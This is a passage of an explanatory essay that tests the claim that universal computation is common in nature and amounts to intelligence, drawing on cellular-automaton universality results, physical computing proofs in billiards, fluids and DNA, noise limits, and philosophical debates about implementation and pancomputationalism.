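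The 256 elementary rules, which include Rule 110, are at the other end of the scale. Many of them are the same rule with left and right reversed or with 0 and 1 exchanged, and removing the duplicates leaves 88. Meunier proved in *Unraveling simplicity in elementary cellular automata* (2014) that 55 of the 88 are not intrinsically universal.

It is hard to prove that a system can't do something, because there could be a clever encoding nobody has thought of. Meunier's method came from earlier work by Goles, Meunier and colleagues (2009), in *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata*. In their setup, Alice knows the left part of a row, Bob knows the right part, and they want to work out what one cell will be after many steps. They can calculate as much as they like, but they want to exchange as few bits as possible. Goles and colleagues proved that if the rule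 is intrinsically universal, the number of bits must grow in proportion to the length of the row in the worst case. So if Alice and Bob can always manage with far fewer, the rule isn't intrinsically universal.

In Rule 90, for example, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. The effects of different cells add up, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. Alice can therefore work out the answer as if all of Bob's cells were 0, and send him that one bit. Bob does the same for his own cells and adds the two results, so one bit is enough however long the row is.

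Other rules are even simpler. Rule 4 stops changing after one step, and after two steps Rule 46 only shifts the row to the left. Rule 184 is harder to analyze because it has two kinds of particle that move in opposite directions and destroy each other when they meet. Alice needs to tell Bob how many of her particles are left over, which takes only about log n bits for a row of length n.

Meunier lists the other 33 rules as undecided, including Rules 30, 54 and 110, but the true number is smaller. Meunier's own proofs cover two of them, Rule 204, which never changes anything, and Rule 152. A theorem cited by Boyer and Theyssier also excludes Rule 30, Wolfram's favourite example of complex behaviour. It states that no intrinsically universal automaton is surjective, where "surjective" means that every row has a possible predecessor. Rule 30 is surjective because, for any values of a cell and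 its right neighbour, one can choose the left neighbour to give the cell whatever next value is needed.

Rule 30 could still be Turing complete, because a system can be Turing complete without being intrinsically universal. Even Rule 110 may not be intrinsically universal. Wolfram claimed that Cook's construction showed it is, but Ollinger says a careful study of the collisions shows that the construction does not prove this, and he lists the question as open. Cook's proof establishes Turing completeness for one of the 88 elementary rules. Most of Meunier's 55 behave so simply that they are very unlikely to be Turing complete, and nobody knows about the rest. This is compatible with Wolfram's guess that a fair fraction of simple rules are universal, but gives it little support.

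### Counting emulations

Riedel and Zenil (2015), in *Cross-boundary Behavioural Reprogrammability Reveals Evidence of Pervasive Universality*, tried to estimate by computer what share of simple rules are universal. They looked for cases in which one rule can emulate another. Rule 94, for instance, can emulate Rule 90 if each 0 is replaced with 00 and each 1 with 11. Rule 90 turns the row 010 into 101. Rule 94 turns the doubled row, 001100, into 011110 and then into 110011, which is 101 doubled. For every starting row, two steps of Rule 94 on the doubled row reproduce one step of Rule 90 on the original.

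Riedel and Zenil tried every encoding of this type with blocks of up to 15 cells for the elementary rules. They also searched the 65,536 two-state rules with four-cell neighbourhoods, using blocks of up to 12 cells. The proportion of rules that could emulate at least one other rule rose with block length and seemed to be approaching 100%. Riedel and Zenil take this as statistical evidence that universality is pervasive.

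Their own table of which elementary rules were the targets points the other way:

| Rule emulated | What it does to each cell | Emulations found |
|---|---|---|
| 170 | Copies the right neighbour | 35,130 |
| 204 | Leaves the cell as it is | 35,051 |
| 150 | Gives 1 if an odd number of the three cells are 1 | 32,766 |
| 0 | Gives 0 | 576 |
| 16 others together | Various | 447 |

Rules 170, 204 and 150 account for 99% of the total. Meunier's proofs show that 18 of the 20 listed rules are not intrinsically universal, and being able to emulate one of those 18 is not evidence of universality. The 20 include no elementary rule from Wolfram's class 4, the complex class that contains Rule 110.

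Riedel and Zenil reply that trivial cases don't explain their result, because the number of different rules that each rule can emulate also grows. In the larger set of rules, they found simple-looking rules emulating complex-looking ones, which is more impressive. But a complex-looking rule need not be universal. They also define a universal rule as one that can emulate every other rule in its own set, while the usual definition requires it to emulate all cellular automata, of any size.

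A finite list of emulations can't prove that a rule is universal unless it includes a rule already proved universal. Nor is it enough for the list to keep growing. Two steps of Rule 90 have the same effect as one step of Rule 90 on cells spaced twice as far apart, so Rule 90 can emulate itself with blocks of 2, 4, 8, 16 cells and so on. The count of its emulations would therefore never stop rising, even though Rule 90 isn't intrinsically universal.

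Riedel and Zenil admit that their results "could be deceiving", because a random row almost never has the form that an encoding requires. They suggest taking a universal automaton and adding one extra state that spreads to every cell it touches. The new automaton is still universal, since the starting row can omit the extra state. From a random start, however, the extra state takes over almost immediately, so someone who watched only random starts would think the automaton was trivial.

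Zenil later stated the conclusion much more strongly in *Compression is Comprehension*, writing that Turing-universal machines are "of density one", so that "almost all computer programs are capable of universal computation" from a suitable starting state. He cites the experiments with Riedel as the source. Those experiments are a reason to look for such a theorem, but they don't prove one. Boyer and Theyssier had said that they didn't even have an intuition about the answer for cellular automata in general.

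### Programs that stop, and programs that never do

Proofs about random programs describe rather dull behaviour. Cristian Calude and Michael Stay's *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* (2008) shows how to compute, for programs N bits long and any whole number k, a time limit such that a program still running at that point has less than a 1 in 2^k chance of ever stopping. The result assumes a particular kind of probability distribution over running times. "Quickly" is relative, because late stopping times become rare only after about 2^N steps, or around 10^30 for a 100-bit program.

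Zenil and Riedel themselves say that Turing machines that either halt quickly or never halt have density 1. This doesn't strictly contradict the claim that nearly all machines are universal, because a machine might stop at once on a blank tape and still run any program when given the right input. But it weakens the case that typical systems do something sophisticated when nobody has prepared them.

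The proportions can also change completely with the choice of programming language. The lambda calculus, which Church invented in the 1930s, is a universal language in which every program is a function applied to other functions. Combinatory logic is equally powerful, but it has no variables and builds everything from a few fixed parts. René David, Theyssier and colleagues proved in *Asymptotically almost all λ-terms are strongly normalizing* (2013) that, as terms get longer, almost all lambda terms always terminate, whatever the order of the steps. They also proved that almost all long terms in combinatory logic can run forever.

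The reason is similar to the one behind Theyssier's theorem. A long random combinator almost always contains any given short one, including one that loops forever, whereas a long random lambda term almost never contains a given self-contained term. Likewise, a random captive rule with enough states contains any small captive rule, while a random unrestricted rule contains almost no smaller rules.

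Even within the lambda calculus, the answer depends on how one measures length. David and colleagues gave every variable the same size. Maciej Bendkowski and colleagues, in *A Natural Counting of Lambda Terms* (2016), gave a variable a larger size the further it was from the place that introduces it. The language and its programs were the same, but the share of terms that are certain to terminate tended to 0 instead of 1. A claim that most rules are universal must likewise specify which rules it covers and how it measures their size. Premise 1 is therefore true of some families of rules in the limit and unproven for cellular automata in general, and it does not specify which way of counting, if any, fits the laws of nature.

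## Universal computation in physical and living matter

We cannot settle premise 2, that many natural processes are universal systems, by counting rules. A more direct approach is to show that a particular kind of matter can run any program. The evidence comes in three grades: a proof about an idealised model, a working device in a laboratory, and an observation of natural matter doing this unaided. There are many proofs and some devices, but nobody has yet observed a universal computer in nature, apart from people and their machines.

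### Computing with billiard balls

*Conservative Logic* (Fredkin and Toffoli, 1982) presents a model of computation that reflects two features of physical law, reversibility and the conservation of quantities such as energy. Its best-known example is a computer made of billiard balls that roll without friction and bounce without losing energy. A ball on a path stands for 1 and an empty path for 0.

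Suppose the paths of balls a and b cross. A ball that arrives alone goes straight on, but two balls that arrive together knock each other onto new paths. A ball on one of the new paths means "a and b", while a ball that continues along a's original path means "a and not b", or just "not b" if a is always present. "And" and "not" are enough to build any logic circuit, and fixed mirrors can steer the balls from one crossing to the next. As *What is a Billiard Ball Computer?* points out, the balls are indistinguishable, so it doesn't matter which one comes out where.

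A circuit of fixed size has a fixed memory, so a universal machine needs something more, such as moving walls. *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete* (Miranda and Ramos, 2025) proves that a single ball on a flat table with fixed walls is enough. The digits of the ball's horizontal position encode the Turing machine's tape, and curved walls shift the ball to imitate the movement of the machine's head. A finely zigzagged wall reads each symbol by sending the ball left for a 0 and right for a 1. If the computation halts, the ball strikes a wall at a right angle and retraces its path, so no general method can predict whether the ball's motion will ever repeat.

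The zigzag wall is the problem, because reading the square k places from the start requires segments only 3^−(3k+2) times as wide as the interval in which the ball arrives. If that interval is a metre wide, the segments for the tenth square are about 5 × 10^−16 metres wide, less than the width of a proton.

Collisions also magnify errors. Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, estimated in 1982 that even a perfectly built billiard-ball computer would fail within a few hundred collisions, because turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would change their gravitational pull enough to randomise the balls' motion.

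Miranda and Ramos note that a gas of hard spheres is mathematically equivalent to a billiard in many dimensions. But the spheres determine the billiard's shape, and nobody has shown that this billiard contains anything like the walls in their proof.

### Computing with a fluid

Fluids matter more to the argument because Wolfram's main natural example is the weather. Cardona, Miranda and colleagues (2020) proved in *Constructing Turing complete Euler flows in dimension 3* that a steady flow of an ideal fluid can simulate any Turing machine. An ideal fluid is incompressible and has no viscosity, or internal friction.

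Their method turns the tape into a point in a square. The symbols from the head rightwards become the base-3 digits of the point's height y, with 2 standing for 1, and the symbols to the left become the digits of x. For example, the symbols 1, 0, 1 followed by blanks give y = 0.202 in base 3, which is 20/27. Moving the head one cell to the right triples y and drops the leading digit, leaving 0.02, or 2/9. It also divides x by three and adds the dropped digit to the front of x. Stretching one direction by three and squeezing the other by three leaves areas unchanged, which suits an incompressible fluid.

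Cardona and colleagues then extend this operation to a smooth map of a disc, and construct a flow that circulates through a doughnut-shaped region with the disc as its cross-section. A particle that leaves the disc at the point representing one state of the machine returns one lap later at the point representing the next state. The particle eventually enters a certain region if and only if the machine halts with a given output. The starting point depends on which output is being checked, so the flow can confirm a guessed output but doesn't produce the output itself. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) also argues that Turing completeness in this sense differs in important ways from emulating a universal Turing machine.

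This flow satisfies the equations for an ideal fluid only because the geometry was chosen to suit it. The fluid fills a curved three-dimensional space, with a tailored measure of distance inside the doughnut. Viscosity would also stop the computer after finitely many steps, because the flow would slow down exponentially and a particle would cover only a finite stretch of its path.

Later constructions remove some of these limits and add others. Cardona, Miranda and Peralta-Salas (2021), in *Turing universality of the incompressible Euler equations and a conjecture of Moore*, constructed flows that change with time, in a space with up to about 10^35 dimensions. Their *Towards a Fluid computer* (2024) describes a steady flow in ordinary flat space, but the flow has infinite energy. Dyhr, González-Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic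 geometry*, found steady universal flows that viscosity doesn't affect, again in specially shaped spaces.

These restrictions make more sense given the mathematicians' aims. In *Universality in computable dynamical systems*, González-Prieto, Miranda and Peralta-Salas (2025) connect the work to Terence Tao's programme, which hopes to use a computer embedded in a fluid to prove that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. An exotic geometry can be a useful step towards that proof even if no real fluid behaves this way.

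The newest result belongs to a large collection of mathematics that OpenAI released in October 2026, all of it written by an AI model. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), nine of the manuscripts concern a viscous fluid that starts at rest in flat space. An outside force stirs the fluid so that a marked particle reaches a certain region if and only if a chosen Turing machine halts. The release includes formal proofs of the lemmas, but not of the main paper. Even if the result is correct, the program is encoded in the force. For a suitably smooth flow, one can calculate the force that would produce it, so the result is weak evidence about what fluids do without such a carefully chosen force.

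### Counting with molecules

Chemistry has the advantage that molecules come in whole numbers. In 2008, David Soloveichik, Matthew Cook, Erik Winfree and Jehoshua Bruck showed how a well-mixed solution could imitate a register machine, the kind of computer that Conway built in the Game of Life. A register machine holds a few whole numbers. It can add 1 to a number or subtract 1, and it can jump to a different instruction if the number is already 0.

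In the chemical version, the number of R molecules is the number in the register, and a single molecule of type P1, P2 and so on marks the current instruction:

| Operation | Reaction |
|---|---|
| Add 1, then go to instruction 2 | P1 → P2 + R |
| Subtract 1, then go to instruction 3 | P2 + R → P3 |
| If no R is left, go to instruction 4 | P2 → P4 |

The last reaction causes a problem, because P2 can turn into P4 even while some R remains. Soloveichik and colleagues make this reaction very slow, so P2 almost always meets an R first if there is one. If P2 typically meets an R a thousand times faster than it turns into P4, it takes the wrong branch about once in a thousand tries.

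With a constant error rate per step, a long enough computation would almost certainly go wrong. Soloveichik and colleagues therefore slow the branch further as the computation proceeds, so that errors become rarer. For example, if the chance of an error at step t is 1/(1,000t²), the total chance of an error is less than 0.17%, even over infinitely many steps. They proved that networks of this kind can be universal with any error probability above zero, however small, but cannot be universal if the error probability must be exactly zero.

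In this scheme, storing a tape of n binary symbols as one number can take up to 2^n molecules, so 80 symbols could need about as many molecules as 36 grams of water contains. Laboratory circuits have worked differently. In 2011, Lulu Qian and Winfree mixed 130 DNA strands into a circuit that calculated the square roots of four-bit numbers, rounded down, but it could do nothing else.

DNA tiles use fewer molecules by storing symbols in a particular order. Each tile is a small DNA structure with four sticky ends. A tile joins a growing crystal where two of its ends match exposed ends on the crystal, and its other two ends carry symbols for the next row. Each row of the crystal therefore corresponds to one step of a cellular automaton. Winfree proved in 1998 that an idealised version of this system is universal.

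In 2004, Paul Rothemund, Nick Papadakis and Winfree grew crystals whose tiles followed Rule 90, with errors in 1% to 10% of tiles. By 2019, Damien Woods, David Doty and colleagues had a set of 355 tiles and could run different programs by choosing which tiles to use. They ran 21 programs on six-bit inputs, including ones that sorted bits, recognised multiples of 3, counted to 63 and simulated Rule 110. Errors occurred in fewer than one tile in 3,000. In both experiments, people designed every tile and chose every starting row.

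### A possible computer made of RNA

In 2022, the neuroscientist Hessameddin Akhlaghpour proposed that cells contain a universal computer that biologists have not yet discovered. His theory combines RNA with combinatory logic, a language that builds every program from a few fixed parts. One of these parts, K, keeps the first of the two terms after it and discards the second, so Kxy becomes x. In his model, short RNA sequences stand for the parts, and enzymes apply each part's rule by cutting and joining the strand.

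A program such as K(ab)c needs brackets to show where each term ends. RNA can mark these boundaries by folding, because matching stretches of the strand stick together in pairs that nest like brackets. The most plausible version of the model uses only cutting and joining at fixed distances from recognisable sequences, and cells already cut and join RNA.

Akhlaghpour shows that universal computation would not require exotic biochemistry, but his inference that cells probably evolved it is much weaker, because evolution doesn't produce everything that chemistry allows. Nobody has found the required enzymes working together, or a cell using an RNA strand as a program in this way. Finding them would give premise 2 its first example inside a cell.

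| System | Idealised model | Laboratory | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colliding balls | Universal | Logic gates made from swarms of live soldier crabs | No known computer |
| Fluid flow | Universal in special geometries | Simple logic using bubbles in channels | No known computer |
| Molecule counts | Universal with a small chance of error | Fixed DNA circuits | Cells respond to molecule numbers, but no known universal computer |
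| DNA tiles | Universal | Programs with six-bit inputs | No known computer |
| RNA editing | Universal | No complete system | Cells cut and join RNA, but no known universal computer |

### Does reproduction require a computer?

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher and vice-president at Google, attributes the idea that reproduction requires universal computation to the mathematician John von Neumann. If it did, every bacterium would be a natural example of a universal computer, and the right-hand column would look very different.

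In the 1940s von Neumann asked how a machine could build another as complicated as itself. His solution has a constructor, which builds whatever a tape describes, and a copier, which duplicates the tape without interpreting it. A controller runs them in turn. If the tape describes the constructor, copier and controller, they build a new set and give it a copy of the tape. Because the copier duplicates the tape, the tape doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would need to contain another description, and so on forever. A change to the tape can alter the offspring and pass to later generations. Von Neumann worked out a detailed version as a cellular automaton with 29 states per cell.

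In the interview *Could computation connect the origins of life and intelligence?* (Cashin-Garbutt, 2025), Agüera y Arcas calls this essentially a mathematical proof that "in order to replicate, you need to be a computer". He identifies the constructor with the ribosome, which makes proteins, and the copier with DNA polymerase, which copies DNA. He adds that anything that replicates this way is "a general-purpose computing device".

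Von Neumann's design shows that one kind of machine can reproduce, but not that reproduction requires that kind of machine. He treated universal computation and universal construction as separate questions. A universal constructor can build a computer if its tape describes one, so a world that permits universal constructors also permits universal computers. But the constructor could simply follow a list of instructions, such as which part to put where, without being able to run arbitrary programs.

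Simpler replicators need neither ability. Rule 90 isn't intrinsically universal, but under it the pattern 111 becomes 1110111 after two steps, and any finite pattern eventually produces separate copies of itself. This is arguably too trivial to count as self-replication, because the rule copies everything. Christopher Langton's 1984 loop is closer to life. Its 86 cells contain instructions that it uses to build a new loop and then copies into that loop, but it cannot build other machines or run arbitrary programs.

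A bacterium doesn't seem to need universality to reproduce either. A ribosome moves along its message in one direction, three letters at a time, and translates each triplet according to a fixed table of 64 entries. It never writes on the message, so in this role it resembles a finite automaton more than a Turing machine. The ribosome also makes only chains of amino acids, and new cell membrane grows from existing membrane. The bacterium's chemistry as a whole might be universal given unlimited space, but its ability to reproduce doesn't show that it is.

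Zenil and Marshall (2012), in *Some Computational Aspects of Essential Properties of Evolution and Life*, make the opposite inference, calling self-replication "a direct consequence of Turing universality". This inference is also unjustified for physical machines, since a laptop can print its own program but cannot build another laptop. They report a more careful comparison by Bennett, who likened RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, to a single-purpose Turing machine.

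Agüera y Arcas is right that inheritance involves processing information, since cells both copy DNA and use it as instructions. But his experiments, in which self-copying programs arose from random ones, began with a system that could already compute, so they don't show that replication creates a universal computer where there wasn't one before.

### Noise and limited precision

The most serious objection to many of the physical proofs is that they store an unlimited tape in the exact position of one object. If noise blurs that position by a thousandth of the available range, only about a thousand positions can be told apart, which is enough for six base-3 digits. A longer tape would require telling apart positions that are closer together than the noise allows.

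Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved a version of this idea in 1998. Even a very small amount of noise reduces an analogue device to the power of a finite automaton if the device has a fixed number of analogue variables, each with a limited range, and must give the right answer with a probability clearly better than chance.

Some common types of noise limit the device even more. Maass and Eduardo Sontag showed in 1999 that if the noise can occasionally push the device from any state to any other, as noise with a bell-shaped distribution can, its output for a long input can depend only on the last few symbols. It could not reliably determine whether the first symbol was a 1, which a finite automaton with three states can do easily.

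The fluid computers are vulnerable to disturbances. Cardona and colleagues cite a proof that no Turing-complete system on a compact space (roughly, one of limited extent) can be robust to them. Dyhr and colleagues acknowledge that their viscous flows are just as fragile.

Peter Gács showed that universal computation can survive noise, using cellular automata in which every cell has a small chance of breaking the rule at every step. The easiest design to understand is a three-dimensional one that he published with John Reif in 1988. It copies each cell of a one-dimensional universal automaton across an entire plane. At each step, every cell in the plane first adopts the majority value among itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. The planes then carry out the next step of the computation.

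The vote removes errors because the north-eastern corner of an isolated patch of wrong cells has two correct neighbours, so it changes back. This exposes the next corner, and the patch shrinks until it disappears. If errors are rare enough, patches disappear faster than new errors accumulate. Gács had already proved in 1986 that even a one-dimensional automaton can compute reliably, but his design was much more complicated. In it, groups of cells act as larger cells, which form still larger ones, with error correction at every level.

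The two sets of results are compatible because Gács's automata gain memory by adding cells, whereas the devices Maass and Orponen studied can gain it only through greater precision. Living things also store information in many discrete units. DNA has four letters, and repair enzymes help bacteria keep copying errors to about one letter in a billion or fewer. But discrete units don't guarantee reliable storage. Changing a single cell can disrupt the gliders in Rule 110, and Cook's proof includes no way to repair them.

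The weather would have great difficulty computing the way the fluid proofs describe. Even if we could locate a speck of dust to within a thousandth of a millimetre in a storm a thousand kilometres wide, its position would hold only about 25 base-3 digits in each direction, and collisions with air molecules would keep changing the last of them.

Gács's approach is more promising for the weather, because the atmosphere has room for enormous numbers of eddies and sunlight supplies energy that could in principle power error correction. Some atmospheric patterns do survive disturbance, such as Jupiter's Great Red Spot, which astronomers have watched for well over a century. But one lasting vortex doesn't show that an atmosphere can store any message and restore damaged symbols. On Earth, small disturbances tend to grow, which is why detailed forecasts lose their value after about two weeks. Nobody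 has identified anything in a storm that would protect a running program, though the noise theorems don't prove that a storm cannot be universal.

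## When a physical process counts as carrying out a computation

The universality proofs for fluids and billiard balls each supply an encoding that maps the motion of matter to the steps of a machine. Philosophers say that a physical system *implements* a computation it carries out, and they disagree about which encodings are good enough for implementation. If any encoding is good enough, even a rock implements every finite computation, probably including a brain's. Anyone who thinks running the right program is enough for having a mind would then have to conclude that minds are everywhere.

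### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton that has no inputs or outputs. An open system is one that outside influences such as light and gravity can reach. Consider an automaton with three states that controls a traffic light, going from green to amber, from amber to red, and from red back to green. For the physical system we can borrow an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, a rock warming in the morning sun. Suppose it warms by one degree an hour:

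| Time | Rock's temperature | State of the automaton |
|---|---|---|
| 6:00 | 10 °C | Green |
| 7:00 | 11 °C | Amber |
| 8:00 | 12 °C | Red |
| 9:00 | 13 °C | Green |
| 10:00 | 14 °C | Amber |
| 11:00 | 15 °C | Red |

We can define "green" as 10 °C or 13 °C, "amber" as 11 °C or 14 °C, and "red" as 12 °C or 15 °C. Under this encoding, the rock goes through the automaton's states in the right order. The same method works for an automaton that goes through a million states if we divide the morning into a million intervals and label each one.

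The trick would fail if the rock returned to an earlier physical state that now needed a different label. Putnam therefore used the rock's total state, down to the last particle, instead of its temperature. He argued that the total state never repeats, because changing radiation and gravity from outside always leave some trace.

John Searle, another philosopher, made a similar but less detailed argument in 1990. He claimed that, under the right interpretation, his wall was running WordStar, a word processor of the time. He concluded that computation exists only relative to an observer and is not a physical property.

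Putnam took his result to show that computation cannot be the foundation for a theory of the mind. Neither philosopher argued that walls and rocks think. Putnam's argument threatens premise 4, which identifies intelligence with sophisticated computation. If every object carries out every finite computation, computation cannot explain why people can solve problems and rocks cannot.

### What Chalmers requires of an implementation

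In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) replies that Putnam's encoding matches only one run of the automaton. To implement the rule that green leads to amber, a system must go to amber whenever it is in green, however it got there. The rock doesn't do this, because if it is at 10 °C in the evening, it will cool to 9 °C, which has no label, and even in the morning a cloud could keep it at 10 °C.

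The rules must also hold for states that never occur. Suppose the traffic light has a fourth state, flashing, which it enters only after a fault and which leads to red. On a morning without faults, the table above would be the same. But nothing about the rock corresponds to flashing, or makes it true that flashing would lead to red.

Chalmers then shows that a small addition overcomes both objections. Suppose the rock contains a reliable clock and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. When the dial is at 1, successive clock readings stand for green, amber, red and so on. When it is at 2, they stand for flashing, red, green and so on. Every rule now holds whatever the weather, so the clock and dial implement the four-state automaton. By the same method, they implement every other automaton without inputs. Chalmers accepts this, but he thinks it shows only that such automata are too simple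 to describe a mind. Each goes through a sequence of states fixed by its starting state, whereas a person would have acted differently if the world had been different.

Adding inputs makes a computation harder to implement, but a simple machine can still implement a complex one. Suppose one machine outputs 0 whatever number it receives, and another works out whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. The two are indistinguishable from outside. If we add a dial and a recorder that stores every input to the first machine, each history of inputs leaves the recorder in a different state. We can then label that state with the state the prime tester would have reached after the same history. Under this encoding, the first machine implements the prime tester. Chalmers finds this result counterintuitive but sees no way to avoid it for automata of this kind.

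He solves this by requiring separate parts. In what he calls a *combinatorial state automaton*, each state is a list of values, like those in the cells of a cellular automaton or on the squares of a Turing machine's tape. To implement it, a physical system must have a distinct region for each item on the list, and the rules must hold for every combination of values. For example, a ring of 100 cells following Rule 110 has 2^100 possible states, or about 10^30. A rock would need 100 regions that someone could set to any of those combinations and that would then change according to Rule 110. Ordinary rocks have nothing like this structure, and Searle's wall almost certainly has no parts that respond to one another as WordStar's do.

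### Objections to Chalmers's account

An enormous system could still satisfy Chalmers's definition without really carrying out the computation. If every part kept a record of the previous state of all the parts, we could label the records as we labelled the recorder's states. In a system with three parts, each record would triple in length at every step, so after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10^47 times as long. No real system could do this, but Chalmers thinks the logical possibility alone suggests that his definition is incomplete. He suggests that it may need to require a uniform mechanism behind each rule. The definition may also be too strict in requiring separate regions, because computers with virtual memory can move an item in a program from one location to another.

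Anderson and Piccinini propose a different restriction in *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024). We must be able to learn exactly as much about the course of the computation from the exact physical state as from the computational state. The warming rock fails this test. If we know only that the automaton is in green, we can't tell whether it is there for the first or second time, but we can if we know that the rock is at 13 °C. The clock and dial seem to fail for the same reason, since we can work out from the clock reading how far the run has gone.

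Other critics ask why it should matter what a system would have done in other circumstances. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that every open system implements the *trace* of an automaton's run over a limited time, meaning the sequence of states the automaton actually goes through. In 1989, the philosopher Tim Maudlin had raised a related puzzle about consciousness. Suppose we block a connection that a conscious machine is not using at the moment. This changes what the machine would have done in other circumstances, but it is hard to believe that blocking the connection could change what the machine is experiencing now.

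That is a serious problem for people who explain consciousness by computation, but much less of one for a theory of intelligence. Problem-solving and general intelligence are abilities, and an ability is partly a matter of what a system would do if things were different. For example, replaying a chess champion's moves from a brilliant game will probably lead to a loss or an illegal move once the opponent plays something new.

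Oron Shagrir argues that existing theories of implementation allow one physical system to implement several complex automata at once. If implementing the right automaton is enough for a mind, such a system might have several minds. Chalmers had already accepted that a computer running two sophisticated AI programs might have more than one. This makes minds harder to count, but it is no reason to expect a rock to have one.

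### Aaronson's waterfall

Jack Copeland objects that Putnam and Searle build their encodings after the fact. We could label the rock's temperatures only because we already knew how the rock would warm and what the automaton would do. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has similarly asked how much of the computation the encoding itself performs, using ideas from computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems.

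Suppose someone claims that a waterfall plays chess. To get a move from it, we would have to translate the board position into a starting state of the water, let the water fall, and translate its final state into a move. A suitable encoding exists, because if the starting state s leads to the final state t, we can label s with a chess position and t with a good move in that position. But we have to find that move before we can label t with it.

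Aaronson conjectures that for any program that plays chess by consulting a waterfall, there is an equally good program that doesn't consult one and needs about the same time and memory, so the waterfall never helps. A chess computer, by contrast, helps even someone who knows only how the pieces are named. That person can enter a position and read out the reply, but would have no idea what to play without the computer.

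In general, the encoding must be too weak to solve the problem by itself. Factoring 15, for instance, is trivial if the encoding writes it as 3 × 5. Complexity theorists need a similar rule when they show that problem B is at least as hard as problem A by translating A into B, since an overly powerful translator could solve A without using B. Cook's proof for Rule 110 satisfies this requirement, because a fixed recipe turns any program into a starting row of gliders without running the program.

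Aaronson's conjecture is plausible but unproven. Strictly, the comparison should use chess on larger and larger boards, because complexity theory is about how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, and ordinary chess has a board of fixed size.

### A storm that is said to think

Suppose someone claims that a hurricane is thinking about a chess problem. Chalmers's standard would require different regions of air to represent different pieces. If we altered one region so that it represented a bishop on another square, the winds would have to go on to represent a reply suited to the new position. Aaronson's standard would require that someone who couldn't solve the problem could still translate the winds into chess moves. Nobody has proposed an encoding that meets either standard, so although one may exist, we have no reason to believe the claim.

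The hurricane does much better as a computer of its own weather. Thermometers and barometers provide a simple encoding, and tomorrow they will show that day's temperature and pressure without our having to calculate anything. But any object "computes" its own future in this sense. To show that the hurricane can run other programs, we would need an encoding that lets us put those programs into the air and read out the results.

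### Three versions of pancomputationalism

*Pancomputationalism* is the view that everything computes, but people use the word for claims of very different strength:

| Claim | What it means for a rock |
|---|---|
| Everything implements every computation | The rock runs WordStar and a brain's program |
| Everything implements some computation | The rock implements at least one automaton, perhaps a very dull one |
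| A computation can describe everything | A laptop can simulate the rock |

Putnam's argument supports a form of the strongest claim, called *unlimited* pancomputationalism. If his argument were correct, the first three premises of Wolfram's argument would be almost unnecessary, because every rock would be running a brain's program. But then calling a system intelligent because of its computations would not distinguish it from anything else.

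Chalmers rejects the unlimited version and accepts the limited one, on which everything implements some computation. Under his definition, every system implements at least an automaton with a single state, which it never leaves. Critics complain that this still puts rocks and laptops in the same category. Defenders answer that explanations depend on which computations a system implements, and a rock's are very different from a laptop's. Defenders also have to deal with the fact that we can model a galaxy as a cellular automaton with large or small cells and many different rules. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they must either accept that the galaxy carries out all these computations at once or find a reason to single one out.

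The claim about description is weaker still. A computer can simulate digestion, but that doesn't make the stomach a computer.

Some writers go further and hold that the universe is itself a computer. Dodig-Crnkovic (2012), in *Alan Turing's Legacy*, defends the view that nature physically computes its own development, and traces it to Konrad Zuse, who suggested in 1967 that the universe might run on cellular automata. Little direct evidence supports this view, and most mainstream physics treats quantities such as position as continuous. Even if Zuse was right, it wouldn't follow that storms behave intelligently.

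### Computing as a function

The mechanistic account in Piccinini's *Physical Computation* (2018) excludes most of nature. It defines a computing system as a mechanism whose parts have the function of processing something according to a rule that doesn't depend on the particular material. A calculator qualifies because gears or transistors can do the same arithmetic. A stomach doesn't qualify because its function requires breaking down actual food, and a hurricane doesn't because it has no function.

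This account has the advantage of explaining mistakes. If a faulty calculator gives 5 as the sum of 2 and 2, we want to say that it added incorrectly. On a purely causal account, it correctly computed some other function.

Zenil (2012), in *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test*, considers it dogmatic to rule out hurricanes, planetary systems and digestion as computers in advance. He proposes asking how programmable a system is. His test starts the system in many different ways and uses a data-compression program to estimate how much its behaviour changes. Zenil doesn't say whether hurricanes would pass. They might prove sensitive, since small disturbances in the atmosphere tend to grow, but programming a system also requires knowing which disturbance will produce the result we want.

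Zenil's complaint is fair for premise 2. If a storm could run any program we put into it, it would be strange to deny that it computed just because it had no function. The mechanistic account may best describe what engineers and neuroscientists mean by computing, but using it here would settle by definition whether storms compute.

Premise 2 requires that many natural systems implement a *universal* computer, with parts that would respond correctly to any program and an encoding that doesn't itself perform the computation. This doesn't require unlimited pancomputationalism, but it does require more than the limited version, which is true even if nearly everything in nature implements only trivial automata.

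## Why being able to run any program is not intelligence

Even if premise 2 is true and many natural systems are universal, it doesn't follow that any of them is intelligent, because a system that could run a program may never run it. Premise 3 implies that each of them could carry out a brain's computation, but premise 4 implies intelligence only in systems that actually carry it out.

### One rule, two starting rows

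We can check this by hand with Rule 110. Start with a row in which 0s and 1s alternate forever:

| Step | Row |
|---|---|
| 0 | …01010101… |
| 1 | …11111111… |
| 2 | …00000000… |
| 3 | …00000000… |

Each 0 has a 1 on both sides and becomes 1, and each 1 has a 0 on both sides and stays 1, so the whole row becomes 1s. At the next step every 1 becomes 0, and the row never changes after that.

Someone could use the gliders in Cook's universality proof to build a very different starting row, one that encodes a factoring program and the number 1,591. The row would be very long, but after enough steps it would contain patterns that represent the factors 37 and 43. If the row encoded 1,517 instead, the same program would find 37 and 41.

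Both rows follow the same eight-entry table, so the rule can't be why only one of them factors numbers. The prepared row isn't enough by itself either, because Rule 204 never changes any cell and so would leave it as it was. Factoring depends on the rule and the row together, but everything specific to factoring is in the row.

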